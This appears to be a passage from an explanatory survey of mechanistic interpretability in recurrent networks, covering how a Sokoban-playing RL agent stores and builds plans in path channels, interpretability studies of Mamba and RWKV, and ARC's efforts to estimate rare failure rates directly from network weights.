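In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent has to push boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. It cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game well by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game's rules. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activity value for every square of the board.

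In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an agent plans ahead. They trained linear decoders on the 32 values at each square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other decoders predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both sets of decoders did far better than decoders that saw only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

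Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the decoder's direction for "never" to the hidden state on the squares of the short route, and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used random directions of similar length.

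| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, decoder directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, decoder directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions made the agent take the other route about 30% of the time in most cases, with large differences between sets of directions. A control is necessary because disturbing the hidden state is sometimes enough to change the route. The decoder directions worked much more often, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan.

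In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan in individual channels of a similar agent. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels" that mark future movements. For example, a high value at a square in a channel for pushing right means a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold the next few moves and others hold moves more than ten steps away, so the agent can store two plans that cross the same square at different times.

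Having the plan in separate channels made the weights between them readable. The network builds a plan in roughly this way.

1. Weights from the image activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Recurrent weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker weights add turns, so a path usually turns only when it cannot continue straight.
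3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same recurrent weights carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets another path take over.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. When they deleted the weights between the channels for pushing down and pushing right, two equally good plans stayed active instead of one suppressing the other. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 helped the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

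To test the path channels as a group, they erased what each channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from its current input. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. The test leaves each channel's immediate response to the board intact, so it shows where the agent stores its long-term plans but not which channels the agent could do without entirely.

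Directly editing the path channels also changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along decoder directions. Direct edits succeeded 86.3% of the time for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for decoder edits. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoders also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

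The mechanism also explains why the agent prefers short paths. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not reflect this penalty, since their activity does not fall as a path gets longer. The agent chooses short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing effect to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

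They found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different starting weights. Still, they describe the agent as only partially reverse-engineered. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and their account does not predict how many levels the agent will solve.

### Recurrent language models

Most large language models are transformers, which look back at all the earlier tokens (words or parts of words) at every step. Mamba and RWKV instead compress the earlier text into a recurrent state. In Mamba, each token also determines how much of the old state survives. In simplified form, one entry of the state follows

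h_t = e^(−Δ_t) h_(t−1) + Δ_t u_t

where u_t comes from the current token and the gate Δ_t depends on it too. At Δ = 0.1 the entry keeps 90% of its old value, and at Δ = 3 it keeps 5%.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three methods developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV: steering the output by adding a vector to the activity, reading the model's prediction from its intermediate layers, and recovering correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most of the methods worked, and using the compressed state improved some of them.

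Later work looked for where Mamba stores particular information. To complete a sentence about what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, a model has to work out that the state is Washington, which the prompt never mentions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) found such intermediate concepts in Mamba's recurrent state, in a form that a decoder could turn into words. Transformers also hold such concepts in the activity they pass from layer to layer, but they have no recurrent state to carry them from token to token. Editing the concepts in Mamba did not always change the output as expected. The effect depended on the task, how the researchers constructed the edit and where they applied it.

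Even a clear phenomenon may not come from a single part of a network. Mamba's gates respond unusually strongly to tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) calls this the state sink and investigates which units cause it. In the first version of Mamba, the channels that responded most strongly also carried the causal effect. In Mamba-2, more than one set of units could account for the effect, so finding one such set does not show that it is the only one. Testing one set at a time can therefore mislead, as with the two directions that each carried enough evidence for a decision.

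*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) identifies layer 20 of a Mamba model as a bottleneck for information. It attributes the bottleneck to a fixed gate setting that prevents the input from controlling the flow. This explanation is doubtful as a general account of Mamba, because the gate also has an input-dependent part and the state sink consists of differences in the gate between tokens.

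These three studies all concern Mamba, and their results are closer to a partial map than to an algorithm like the one in the Sokoban agent.

### From mechanism to error rate

The accounts differ in what they explain as well as in how much of the network they cover.

| Network | Mechanism | Main test | Error rate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 parameters | Complete | Comparison with measured accuracy | Yes |
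| 32 parameters | Nearly complete | Comparison with measured accuracy | Yes, about as efficiently as sampling |
| 432 parameters | 5 of 16 neurons | Hand-built network using the same idea | No |
| Hidden Markov imitator | How switches begin and end | Ablation and enhancement | No |
| Sokoban agent | How it stores and builds plans | Edits to activity and weights | No |
| Mamba | Where it holds some information | Edits, with mixed results | No |

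Interventions can confirm a mechanism without much precision. If silencing the kick neurons stops all switching, an error of a few per cent in our estimate of their weights hardly matters. An error rate can depend on much smaller differences. In about 4% of lists of ten Gaussian numbers, the second-largest number lies within 0.01 of either the largest or the third largest. An account that gets these comparisons wrong by 0.01 could therefore give the wrong order for up to about 4% of lists, which is almost as many as the 4.7% that the 432-parameter network itself gets wrong.

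By this standard, a formula that fits a neuron's activity with an R² of 0.99 is still crude, since its typical error is a tenth of the activity's standard deviation.

Recurrence can also compound a small error in a weight. Suppose the running-maximum circuit keeps only 0.99 of the old maximum at each step. If the first of ten numbers is 1.5 and remains the largest, the circuit holds it as 1.5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 1.37 when the last number arrives. It would then treat a final number of 1.4 as a new maximum, although 1.4 is the second largest. Other neurons might correct this mistake, much as a and c balance in the 10-parameter network and as weak modes seem to do in Hawes and Nolan's path integrators. An account that rounds the weights would hide the mistake, because 0.99 becomes 1, and could also miss the correction.

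Whether an explanation needs this much precision depends on its purpose. The Sokoban account is already good enough to steer the agent and to predict which of two paths it will choose. ARC is interested in failures too rare to find by sampling. If a network fails on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but an estimate from the weights might still reveal the risk. A person doesn't have to be able to follow such an estimate, and ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

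ARC is now looking for algorithms that produce these estimates automatically. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success with wide feedforward networks with random weights. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs, and it clearly beats sampling. Trained recurrent networks will probably be harder because their weights are not random and running one for many steps is like passing through many layers. For a contest to find better algorithms, ARC raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32 because, as Hilton explained, its existing methods work poorly on deep networks.
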